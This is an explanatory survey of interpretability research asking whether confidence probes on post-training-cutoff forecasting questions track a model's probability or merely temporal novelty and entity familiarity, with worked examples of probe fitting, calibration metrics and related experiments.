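# Do confidence probes on future events read a model's probability or only unfamiliarity?

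## What a confidence probe is and why it is tested on events after the training cutoff

A confidence probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to estimate how likely an event is, or how likely the model's answer is to be right. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector (a list of thousands of numbers) for each token. These vectors, called activations, are the probe's input. Training the probe does not change the model.

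Models will state a probability on request, but the number is often inaccurate. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, worked with an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model whose stated confidence averaged about 50%, while only about 37% of its answers were right. A probe might do better by reading the model's activations instead of relying on the probability it states.

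Researchers often test confidence probes on events that happened after the model's training ended, because the model cannot have memorised how they turned out. But these events are also unfamiliar to the model, and unfamiliarity may itself affect the activations. A probe that scores well may therefore be reading the model's probability or only detecting that a question is unfamiliar.

### Training a linear probe

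Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. She runs the model on a few thousand questions and saves one vector *h* for each, usually from a middle layer at the question's last token. She lets the model answer, then labels each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Finally she fits a logistic regression from the vectors to the labels:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

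*w* holds one weight for every number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. For example, with h = (2, −1), w = (0.5, 1) and b = 0.4, the total is 1 − 1 + 0.4 = 0.4, and the probe's output is about 0.60. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, fits this formula separately at several layers, once on vectors from before the model answers and once on vectors from after.

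Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p when the answer was right and −log(1 − p) when it was wrong. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer was right and 2.30 if it was wrong, so the loss penalises confident errors heavily. Sarfati and colleagues point out that minimising this loss pushes the output toward the observed frequency of right answers, which is why we can read it as a probability.

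A linear probe can still fit noise. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) has 444 programming tasks and 2,560 numbers per task, so a probe could match the training labels by chance. Its method rescales every number to the same spread, keeps only the combinations that carry 95% of the variance, and fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, using only the training tasks at each step.

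A cruder method needs no regression. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) take the average vector over questions the model got right, subtract the average over questions it got wrong, and measure how far a new vector lies along that direction. About 160 trivia questions were enough for a robust result. The output is a position on a line, which can rank questions but needs a further fitting step to be converted into a probability such as 70%.

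The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that high probe accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to decide. Whichever method a researcher uses, a probe can find a pattern that plays no part in the model's forecast.

### The quantity the probe should recover

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, such as 0.7 that a bill will pass. Whether language models have credences is disputed. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three common ways to measure them: ask the model for a number, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability the model gives to the word "True". They doubt that any of these reliably tracks a credence. They also doubt that probes can settle whether models have credences. A probe that predicts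 whether statements are true shows that the activations hold information about truth, but that information may not function as a belief, and even if it does, the belief may not have a degree. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats a credence as a hidden quantity that nobody can read off a model's weights.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) avoids part of the dispute by testing behaviour. It puts 16 differently worded requests to each model about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some requests ask for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. A bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not is worth taking if the event's probability is above one third,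 so a model that gives a probability of 60% should accept it. Smolin and Wilder fit a single number between 0 and 1 to each case. For highly capable models, this number predicts responses left out of the fit, and one direct request for a probability recovers over 90% of the predictive power of all 16 requests.

A probe can be tested against credence in this sense, meaning the single number that best accounts for a model's forecasts and choices. Such a number accounts for the behavior of weak models much less well. Probing requires access to activations, which researchers mostly get with small open models, and for some of these the credence that a probe is meant to measure may be less clearly defined.

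### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is calibrated if events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Three measures recur in this literature.

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** groups predictions of similar probability into bins, takes the gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting by bin size. If a model is right on six of ten answers it rated 0.9 and on five of ten it rated 0.5, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the ECE is 0.15.
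- **The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not; one of each averages 0.34.
- **AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is guessing. If right answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and wrong ones 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the correct order, which gives 0.75.

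For probes that predict events, AUROC compares events that happened with events that did not.

The measures can disagree badly. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and one question about each: will he become pope? One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, among them the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Working out the scores gives:

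| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| Favours five front-runners | 0.010 | 0.0085 | 0.98 |

The uninformative forecaster has perfect calibration. A low ECE therefore says little about a probe unless AUROC or the Brier score backs it up.

Brier scores also need a baseline, because a constant forecast scores well when most events turn out the same way. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on resolved betting-market questions. On those that resolved from 30 June 2025 onward, always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" scored 0.216. Claude Opus 4.1 did modestly better at 0.183, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B did worse at 0.234.

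AUROC can also mislead, because any feature that correlates with success will raise it. The probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reached 0.881, but prompt length alone reached 0.657.

### Why the questions come from after the cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, no text entered its training data. For events before that date, it is hard to tell whether the model is forecasting or remembering. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which a model often reproduced past economic figures almost word for word. It still did so when identifying details were hidden or when it was told to respect the historical date. A confidence probe tested on questions about events before the cutoff could score well by detecting that the model has the answer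 stored.

A model cannot recall the answer to a question that resolves after its training cutoff. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that a model's weights are frozen after training, so anything that happens later is in its future. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) applies the same reasoning to labour-market predictions, testing the model on the period after the cutoff, when it has to extrapolate because exact recall is no longer possible.

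Whether a question is post-cutoff depends on the model. Li and colleagues' late questions begin after the March 2025 cutoff they list for Opus 4.1, but well before the January 2026 cutoff they list for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stated cutoffs are also unreliable, as Paleka and colleagues warn.

If the events did happen after the training cutoff, the model cannot have memorized their outcomes. A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones must then use something available before the event: general knowledge of how such events turn out, evidence in the prompt, or a feature of the question that correlates with success. The model's unfamiliarity with the topic could be such a feature, so the probe's success does not show that it reads the model's forecast.

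### Two things a confidence probe can predict

Some probes learn to predict whether an event happens. The label is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not, as in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which trains models on questions of the form "Will event E occur by resolution time s?" *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) trains probes on labels of this kind, but for fiction. These probes predict what type of event comes next in a story, and the model gives no answer that could be right or wrong.

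Other probes learn whether the model's own answer is right. Sarfati and colleagues and Kale both use this correctness label.

One question shows the difference. Chandak and colleagues include a forecasting question about whom Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. The answer was Yulia Svyrydenko. Turn it into a yes-or-no question, whether parliament would confirm Svyrydenko by that date, and put it to two hypothetical models:

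| Model's credence that she is confirmed | Its answer | Event label | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | No | 1 | 0 |

The event label depends only on what happened, so it is the same for every model, while the correctness label depends on the model's answer. The question in its original open form has no event label until someone names a candidate, so only a correctness probe can use it directly.

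The two kinds of probe should also give different numbers for the same credence. If a model has credence 0.3 in the confirmation, an event probe should output 0.3. A correctness probe should output 0.7, because the model answers "no" and gives that answer a 70% chance. For any yes-or-no question, a correctness probe should output the larger of the credence and one minus the credence, so it should give 0.95 whether the credence is 0.05 or 0.95.

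This makes correctness probes more likely to pick up unfamiliarity than probes trained on the event label. A model usually makes more mistakes about things that weren't in its training data, so unfamiliarity usually predicts the correctness label. It predicts the event label only if the unfamiliar questions in the probe's training set happened to resolve "yes" more or less often than the rest.

### The novelty explanation and the credence explanation

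On the credence explanation, a confidence probe succeeds because it reads the model's own probability. On the novelty explanation, it succeeds because it detects temporal novelty, which means that a text is about things that came after the model's training data or are absent from it. Such a probe would have learned how often the model is right about new things and about old ones, and would output little more than that.

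A probe that sorts statements into true and false can give a misleading score to a statement about an unfamiliar subject. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that a probe with a single axis has no separate region for statements about entities absent from training. It has to place them somewhere on the scale from true to false, sometimes at the confident ends.

Distinguishing the two explanations requires a question that is both unfamiliar and easy. One example is whether a company the model has never encountered, with the invented name Tervalin Logistics, will be worth more than a trillion dollars next month. Very few companies are worth that much, so a model can answer "no" with near certainty without knowing anything about Tervalin. If the question is instead whether Tervalin will be worth less than a trillion dollars, the answer is a near-certain "yes".

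| Probe and question | Credence explanation predicts | Novelty explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe, either wording | Near 1 | Low, near the model's usual success rate on unfamiliar questions |
| Event probe, "more than a trillion?" | Near 0 | The share of unfamiliar training questions that resolved "yes" |
| Event probe, "less than a trillion?" | Near 1 | The same share as for "more than a trillion?" |

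One wording is enough to test a correctness probe, but an event probe must be tested on both wordings. If most unfamiliar questions in its training set resolved "no", a probe that detected only unfamiliarity would give the first wording a low score and look right by luck.

The test also assumes that the model is nearly certain. A small model might put the probability at only 60% just because the name is unfamiliar, and a probe output of 0.6 would then accurately reflect the model's poor forecast. Asking the model for its probability and offering it bets like those in Smolin and Wilder would check this assumption.

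Both explanations can be partly true. Unfamiliarity is often a good reason for low confidence. For example, a model with no training data about Tervalin should not be confident about who will run it next year. A probe that reads the model's probability and a probe that reads only unfamiliarity would both give a low number on that question, so no test set of such questions, however large, could distinguish them.

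## What models encode about dates and the present year

Questions about events after the training cutoff concern later dates than other questions. If a model's activations encode the date of a text's subject, a probe can separate new questions from old ones without using any information about how likely an event is. A linear probe can read this date from the activations for events within the training data.

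### Reading a date from the activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran three lists through the Llama-2 models: 37,539 historical figures, 31,321 songs, films and books, and 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. Each input was a name, title or headline, sometimes with a short prompt in front. They trained a linear probe on the last token's activations to predict the year of death, the release date or the publication date.

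They used ridge regression, which picks the weights *w* that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the date of item i, hᵢ is its activation vector, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The score is R², the share of the variation in dates that the probe accounts for on items left out of its training. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average date scores 0.

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
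|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The headlines matter most here because, like forecasting questions, they describe events. If their dates were spread evenly over the eleven years, these scores would mean a typical error of about 2.1 years for the smallest model and 1.6 years for the largest. Errors of that size are small enough to distinguish 2012 from 2019 but too large to distinguish March from June of the same year.

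A small neural network trained on the same activations did no better overall, so a linear probe is enough to read the date. Reading the activations at a full stop placed after the headline improved the result. Confidence probes usually read the last token of a question, which is a similar position.

The probe could score well even if the model has no timeline. The model might have a separate feature for each year, such as "happened in 2016", and the regression could put the years in order by attaching the right number to each feature. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training the probe without any headlines from one year, then scoring it on that year. For each headline, they measured the share of headlines whose predicted dates were closer to its true date than its own predicted date was, so lower is better and chance is 0.5. Holding out the year raised the 70B model's error only from 0.182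 to 0.200. They note that a hierarchy of features that do not follow the boundaries between years could still produce this result.

All the headlines predate Llama-2's training cutoff, so the experiment does not show that the same direction in the activations extends to events absent from the model's training data.

This date reader has the same formula as a confidence probe, without the final step that maps the total to a probability, so a confidence probe can contain a date reader. If a model's answers get worse for later events, logistic regression can lower its loss by giving weight to the date. The constant *b* can then place the dividing line at the training cutoff, even if the model does not mark the event as new.

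### The year a model implies and the year it states

A model may also have its own dividing line between past and future. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues measured it in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026).

One way to estimate which year a model treats as the present is to use verb tense. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was" or "were". Given "In 2040 there", it should continue with "is", "are" or "will". The verb-tense year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. The other method is to ask the model for the current year in ten different wordings. The average of the answers is the stated year.

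Across 13 base models (models trained only to predict text), the verb-tense year differed from the training cutoff year by an average of 0.85 years. An older method, which looks for the month whose Wikipedia text the model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. The verb-tense year fell before the cutoff year in eight models, matched it in four and came after it in one. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the eight, has a cutoff of December 2023 and a verb-tense year of 2022. A version that also estimates the month had an average error of 0.75 years, but for OLMo2-7B it gave January 2029, five years too late.

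The verb-tense year and the stated year come from different parts of training. OLMo2's developers trained it on a large web corpus and then on a smaller, more selective one. Between those stages, the 1B model's verb-tense year moved from 2021 to 2023, and counts of which tenses follow which years in the training text moved in the same direction. The stated year was still erratic at that point, averaging 2011 with a spread of 15 years across the ten wordings. It settled at 2023, with no spread, only after supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example requests and answers. When van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with every year in the examples shifted by a fixed amount, the stated year shifted by about that amount too.

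They then looked for the verb-tense signal inside OLMo2-7B by swapping activations between prompts. Take h₁ from "In 1960, there" and h₂ from "In 2040, there", both at the last token of the year. For a direction *u* of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h₁ + (u · h₂ − u · h₁) u

This replaces the amount of *u* in the first vector with the amount in the second and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If *u* encodes the year's position in time, the model should continue the 1960 sentence as if it were about 2040. A search over directions found one that worked at layers 4 to 22.

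Several controls support the result. A random direction succeeded in 14% of pairs, the share in which both years call for the same tense and nothing has to change. The search found nothing in a model with random weights. Swapping in activations from phrases without a year, such as "In summary there", mostly failed.

In one control, numbers from sums, such as 1789 in "999 − 1 + 1789 is", worked as substitute years more than 90% of the time in several early layers, but only 35% of the time by layer 20. A probe on an early layer might therefore respond to a question about "2031 units", written without a comma, as if it were about the year 2031.

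The tense signal may also depend on an explicit year. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave OLMo2 models 29 prompts that named an event without its date, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there" for the 2026 Games. The models favoured the past tense even for events after the cutoff. The wording may itself encourage this, because people mostly write such sentences about finished events. Still, a forecasting question that says "by 31 March 2026" could produce a signal that the same question without a date does not, so anyone testing a probe should record which questions state a year.

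A model's factual knowledge gives another estimate of what it treats as the present. When asked for facts such as the most recent Olympic host or Nobel laureate, the base OLMo2 models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff only 4% of the time, and a real but older answer 81% of the time. So a model can be trained on text up to 2023, switch tense at 2023, and still name an office-holder from years before.

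Similarity judgements give different years again. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate how alike pairs of years from 1525 to 2524 are. Larger models distinguished most sharply between years near a reference point, which was 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B. These estimates are rough, because the way the numbers are written also affects the ratings. The models also rated future years as more alike than past ones, perhaps because fewer documented events distinguish them. If activations follow the same pattern, it may be easier to build a probe that detects whether a date is in the future than one that tells future dates apart.

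### Telling the model today's date

Forecasting prompts often include today's date. To test whether this updates a model's sense of the present, Van Adrichem and colleagues put "The current year is" and a target year into the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's request. They did this for all 351 years from 1900 to 2250 and counted exact matches.

In an OLMo2-1B model fine-tuned with a system prompt of this kind, the stated year matched the target in 94.6% of cases and the verb-tense year in 1.7%. Whatever the prompt said, the verb-tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030. Other models gave mixed results:

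| Model | Stated year matches | Verb-tense year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, fine-tuned with a dated system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2-7B, standard fine-tuning | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The 1.7% figure is for one small model, and in Gemma-3 4B the verb-tense year moved more often than the stated year. But the two years did not both move reliably in any model tested.

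Most of the targets are also much further from the cutoff than any forecasting question. Naming 2029 in the prompt moved the verb-tense year of the fine-tuned OLMo2-1B to 2029, but naming 2041 gave 2024. The shift to 2029 was also only partial. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured how far the model's tenses, over the whole range of years, were from a clean switch at the target. This error was 0.91 after prompting, compared with 0.09 after they edited the model's weights to put the switch at 2029. There is therefore little evidence on shifts of a year or two, which are what a forecaster needs.

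Weight edits also showed that the year a model states and the year implied by its verb tenses can be changed separately. Edits aimed at verb tense brought the implied year within six years of all eight targets but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year matched every target and left the implied year between 2020 and 2023.

There is therefore no single "now" to correct for in a confidence probe. Suppose a model with a 2023 cutoff is told that the date is November 2025, then asked about an event due in December. The model may repeat the date correctly while its tense signal still marks all of 2025 as the future. If a probe relies on that signal, its output would stay the same when a tester changes the date in the prompt, so an unchanged output does not show that the probe ignores time.

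### Years on a curve, months on a circle

The date direction is only approximately a straight line. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that years from 1700 to 2020 lie along an open, rippled curve in simple word embeddings and inside Gemma 2 2B. An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, found a smooth curve running from old to modern forms of English and Chinese.

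Karkada and colleagues attribute the curve to how often two years appear near each other in text, which depends mainly on how far apart the years are. They proved that embeddings learned from such statistics are made of waves, some varying slowly over the whole period and others quickly. A linear probe can recover the year from the curve because a weighted sum of these waves can approximate a straight line. In their analysis, the probe's squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of waves it can use.

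Months lie on a circle, because December is next to January. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) derives the same circle from a more general theory. If month *m* sits at the point (cos 30*m*°, sin 30*m*°), the output of any linear probe on those two coordinates peaks at one time of year and is lowest six months later. Such a probe can separate January from July, but it needs more components to put the months in order from January to December.

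When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from their Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle. Other words also carry information about the season. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August". Although this result is about word embeddings, it suggests that deleting the dates from a set of forecasting questions will not remove all the information about time. The headline experiment also supports this, since those probes recovered dates from wording alone.

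Models appear to encode the year more dependably than the month or day. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes for the year, month and day in several languages and compared their R² with the models' accuracy on questions about dates and times. Models that represented time more linearly tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.77) and Chinese (0.75), but the link was very weak in Hausa (0.10). It was generally strongest for the year, and varied more with language and format for the month and day. Using only questions that resolve in the same year would remove most of the signal that these studies measured best, though season and month might remain.

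### Whether models use the dates they encode

Gurnee and Tegmark warn that a probe can decode a feature that the model does not use. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later gave a clear example. Asked which month comes six months after August, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B added six and eight in ordinary base-10 arithmetic to get 14, then converted 14 to February. The model also represents the months on a circle, but it did not find the answer by moving halfway around it.

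There is also direct evidence that models use some of the time information they encode. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing the neuron's activity at different values changed the decade in which the model said a famous work was written.

Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, studied Gemma 2 2B using transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate part of a layer using many features that are easier to interpret. They found features that respond to any year, features for particular years, and features for the people and events of a period, such as the language of the coronavirus pandemic. They then inverted the 31 features that respond to any year and asked the model about facts that change over time.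 For questions about 2020, the model had given the answer tied to that year 0.052 more probability than the answer to an undated "most recent" version of the question. After the inversion, it gave the undated version's answer 0.036 more. Changing 31 random features had almost no effect on this difference.

They also observed that more time features became active in layers 8 to 14 as the year in the prompt approached and passed the training cutoff. This would give a probe another way to detect questions about dates near or after the cutoff.

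All these interventions concern tense, arithmetic or the recall of facts. Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor van Adrichem and colleagues asked a model to forecast anything, so their results do not show whether the date signals affect the probability a model gives to a future event.

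## What models encode about what they have seen in training

A probe that separates new questions from old ones might be reading familiarity, meaning whether a person, place or subject appeared in the model's training data, rather than date. A model may have seen no text about a village council election in 1974, while plenty of text already discusses the US presidential election of November 2028, which is still to come. A probe would mark the 2028 election as the newer of the two if it read dates, but as the better known if it read familiarity.

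Comparing only questions from the same week does not control for familiarity, because one question might concern the president of France and another a company founded last month.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signs of familiarity in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

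These labels record what the model can recall, which differs somewhat from what was in its training data. A film's title may appear there many times without the model retaining who directed it, and a lucky guess counts as knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues accept both kinds of error because they wanted only a reasonable split.

They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

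x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, aⱼ is the amount of it present, and b is a constant vector. Training penalises both the error of this approximation and the number of nonzero amounts, so only a few directions are active for any one token. A direction together with its amount is called a latent. People can often work out what a latent responds to by reading the text that activates it.

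Ferrando and colleagues measured how often each latent was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names. The difference between the two rates is the latent's separation score, so a latent active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find latents that work for any kind of entity, they picked those with the highest minimum score across players, films, cities and songs. They excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens.

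The best latents were in the middle layers. One responds to known names, such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Another responds to unknown names, such as the invented player Wilson Brown, the film "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine". Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

Ferrando and colleagues ran the models on the titles of 283 songs released after the training cutoff. The latents for unknown entities were active more often on these titles, and the latents for known entities less often. So new things can register as unfamiliar even when they weren't invented to look strange.

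The check is limited because some titles may appear in the training data, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. A song title is also a new name, whereas many forecasting questions are about new events involving familiar names. The result does not show that a question about a vote in the Ukrainian parliament would activate the unknown latent just because the vote took place after the cutoff.

### Making a model refuse or invent

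To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations, h′ = h + αd, at the end of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. The unmodified model declined to answer some of them, and adding the unknown latent made it decline nearly all. In another example, adding the unknown latent made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known latent lowered the refusal rate slightly. In one case, it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom the unmodified model had declined to describe.

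The latents also affect how the model looks up facts. Certain attention heads, which copy information between tokens, normally carry an entity's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt. Adding the unknown-entity latent made these heads attend less to the name, even when the entity was famous.

A direction computed without an autoencoder has a similar effect in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, subtracted the average activations for obscure and invented Polish athletes from the average for famous ones. Pushing activations toward "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them the other way cut the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies instead. Pushes of the same size in random directions ruined the output but produced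 no refusals in Polish. However, each group had only 42 athletes, and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to compute it.

Steering of this kind shows what a direction can do when someone pushes it hard. The α in the Gemma 2 experiments was large enough to add about twice the length of the whole activation vector. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two latents at values that occur on ordinary prompts. They paired a question about a known entity with one about an unknown entity, copied the latent's value from the second prompt into the first, and calculated

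(refusal rate after copying − refusal rate for known) / (refusal rate for unknown − refusal rate for known)

If a model declines 10% of questions about known entities and 60% about unknown ones, and copying the latent's value raises the 10% to 15%, the result is 0.1. A result of 1 would mean that copying this value alone reproduces the whole difference.

Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect, but copying ordinary values of either latent transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The same method found clear effects for a separate direction that controls refusal, so it could detect an effect. When they replaced the latents with the difference between average activations for known and unknown entities, the results depended on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the "unknown" value in produced much of the refusal behaviour, but copying it out removed little. In Gemma 2 2B,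 copying it out did more than copying it in. The weak removal in Llama could mean that other parts of the model carry the same information.

How much models rely on familiarity when they decide whether to answer is therefore unsettled. A confidence probe could pick up familiarity either way.

### Degrees of familiarity

Invented names may look odd, so a probe that separates them from famous names might be responding to spelling. To control for this, Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, also tested obscure real names. Brzezinka asked four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, for one sentence about each of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes, with similar sets for cities, writers and musicians, and read the activations at the last token of each question.

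A linear probe separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model. Spelling contributes something, because probes also separated obscure athletes from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.91, although the models should have learned almost nothing about either group. Some of this second separation may come from real familiarity with parts of the names.

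The difference between famous and obscure names can also be detected without training a probe. Brzezinka measured how concentrated a layer's activity is by summing the squares of each neuron's share of the total squared activity, where the share is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ². If *k* neurons are equally active and the rest are inactive, the sum is 1/*k*. Either this measure or the entropy of the shares, whichever did better, separated famous from obscure athletes at 0.97 to 1.00. A confidence probe has many ways to pick up a signal this broad.

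In the later study, Brzezinka tested whether familiarity comes in degrees. The dataset contains the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities, spread evenly over ten bands of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a probe to distinguish the three most popular bands from the invented names, then checked whether the probe's score rose with page views among all the real names. This was measured by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

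| Model | Polish-adapted | Correlation with popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | Yes | 0.351 |
| Bielik 11B | Yes | 0.567 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.193 |
| PLLuM-8B, built on Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 0.359 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | No | 0.102 |
| PLLuM-12B, built on Mistral-NeMo-12B | Yes | 0.277 |
| Gemma-4-12B | No | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 0.111 |

Across the twelve models, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 in the Polish-adapted families and never exceeded 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Size does not explain the gap, since Qwen3's correlation barely rose between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The most informative comparison is between the two PLLuM models and the models they were built on, because further training on Polish text raised the correlation by about 0.17 in both. The sample includes only four families, and page views only roughly measure what a model has read, partly because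 they cover a recent year that began after some of the training data ended.

How models store facts may explain the gradation. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compares relations such as country and capital. The more often the two parts of a fact appear together in the training data, the better a linear map from one to the other describes the model's activations. This held throughout training.

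A confidence probe could therefore rely on degrees of familiarity, giving slightly lower confidence as the subject of a question becomes less popular. The number of degrees it can distinguish will depend on the model. On questions about Polish politics, a probe on Bielik might distinguish many, while a probe on Qwen3 might do little more than separate real names from invented ones.

### Wrong answers about familiar names

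If a probe trained to detect wrong answers is actually reading familiarity, it should miss mistakes about familiar subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this on LLaMA-3-8B and a Mistral model, with 12,293 factual sentences to complete. For every wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the mistake as drawing on what the model has stored about the subject. Completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is a mistake of this kind, because the name and the city often occur together.

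| Method, on LLaMA-3-8B | AUROC, mistakes unconnected to the subject | AUROC, mistakes that draw on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone, with no access to the model, nearly matched the probes on the mistakes that probes catch well. On the other mistakes, page views did no better than guessing, and the probes did only modestly better.

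Part of this gap comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the mistakes, since they put a mistake in the harder group when the model relied on the name as heavily as it does for correct answers. But someone using a probe to catch mistakes would not know which kind each one was. When the training and test sets mixed both kinds, detection fell to about 0.8.

Brzezinka's Bielik study found a similar contrast. Among the 42 famous athletes alone, probes for right and wrong answers scored from 0.58 to 0.93, depending on the model and the standard of correctness. With so few names, even 0.93 is only suggestive. The smallest model gave no correct answer about any famous athlete under the strictest standard, although its activations separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly.

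A familiarity score can also be badly calibrated as a probability of being right. When Brzezinka treated the output of a probe that distinguishes names of real entities from invented names as the probability of a correct answer, the expected calibration error was between 0.41 and 0.64. The models got most questions wrong even when the entity was real. The same score still separated Bielik-11B's right answers from its wrong ones moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.76, because that model's accuracy rose from 6% for the least popular band of entities to 68% for the most popular.

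### When the model learned something

Activations can also encode how recently the model saw something in training. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts in a known order. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, such as occupation and date of birth, and replaced each name with a random string like "sjdhf" so that the model could not use what it had learned about that person in its original training. They split the people into six groups and trained on one group after another, with five passes over each. Then they asked about each string using questions worded differently from those in the fine-tuning data, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and saved the activations.

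The average activations for the six groups fell in exactly the order of training when projected onto one direction. The groups contained similar people, so the dates in the facts could not have revealed this order.

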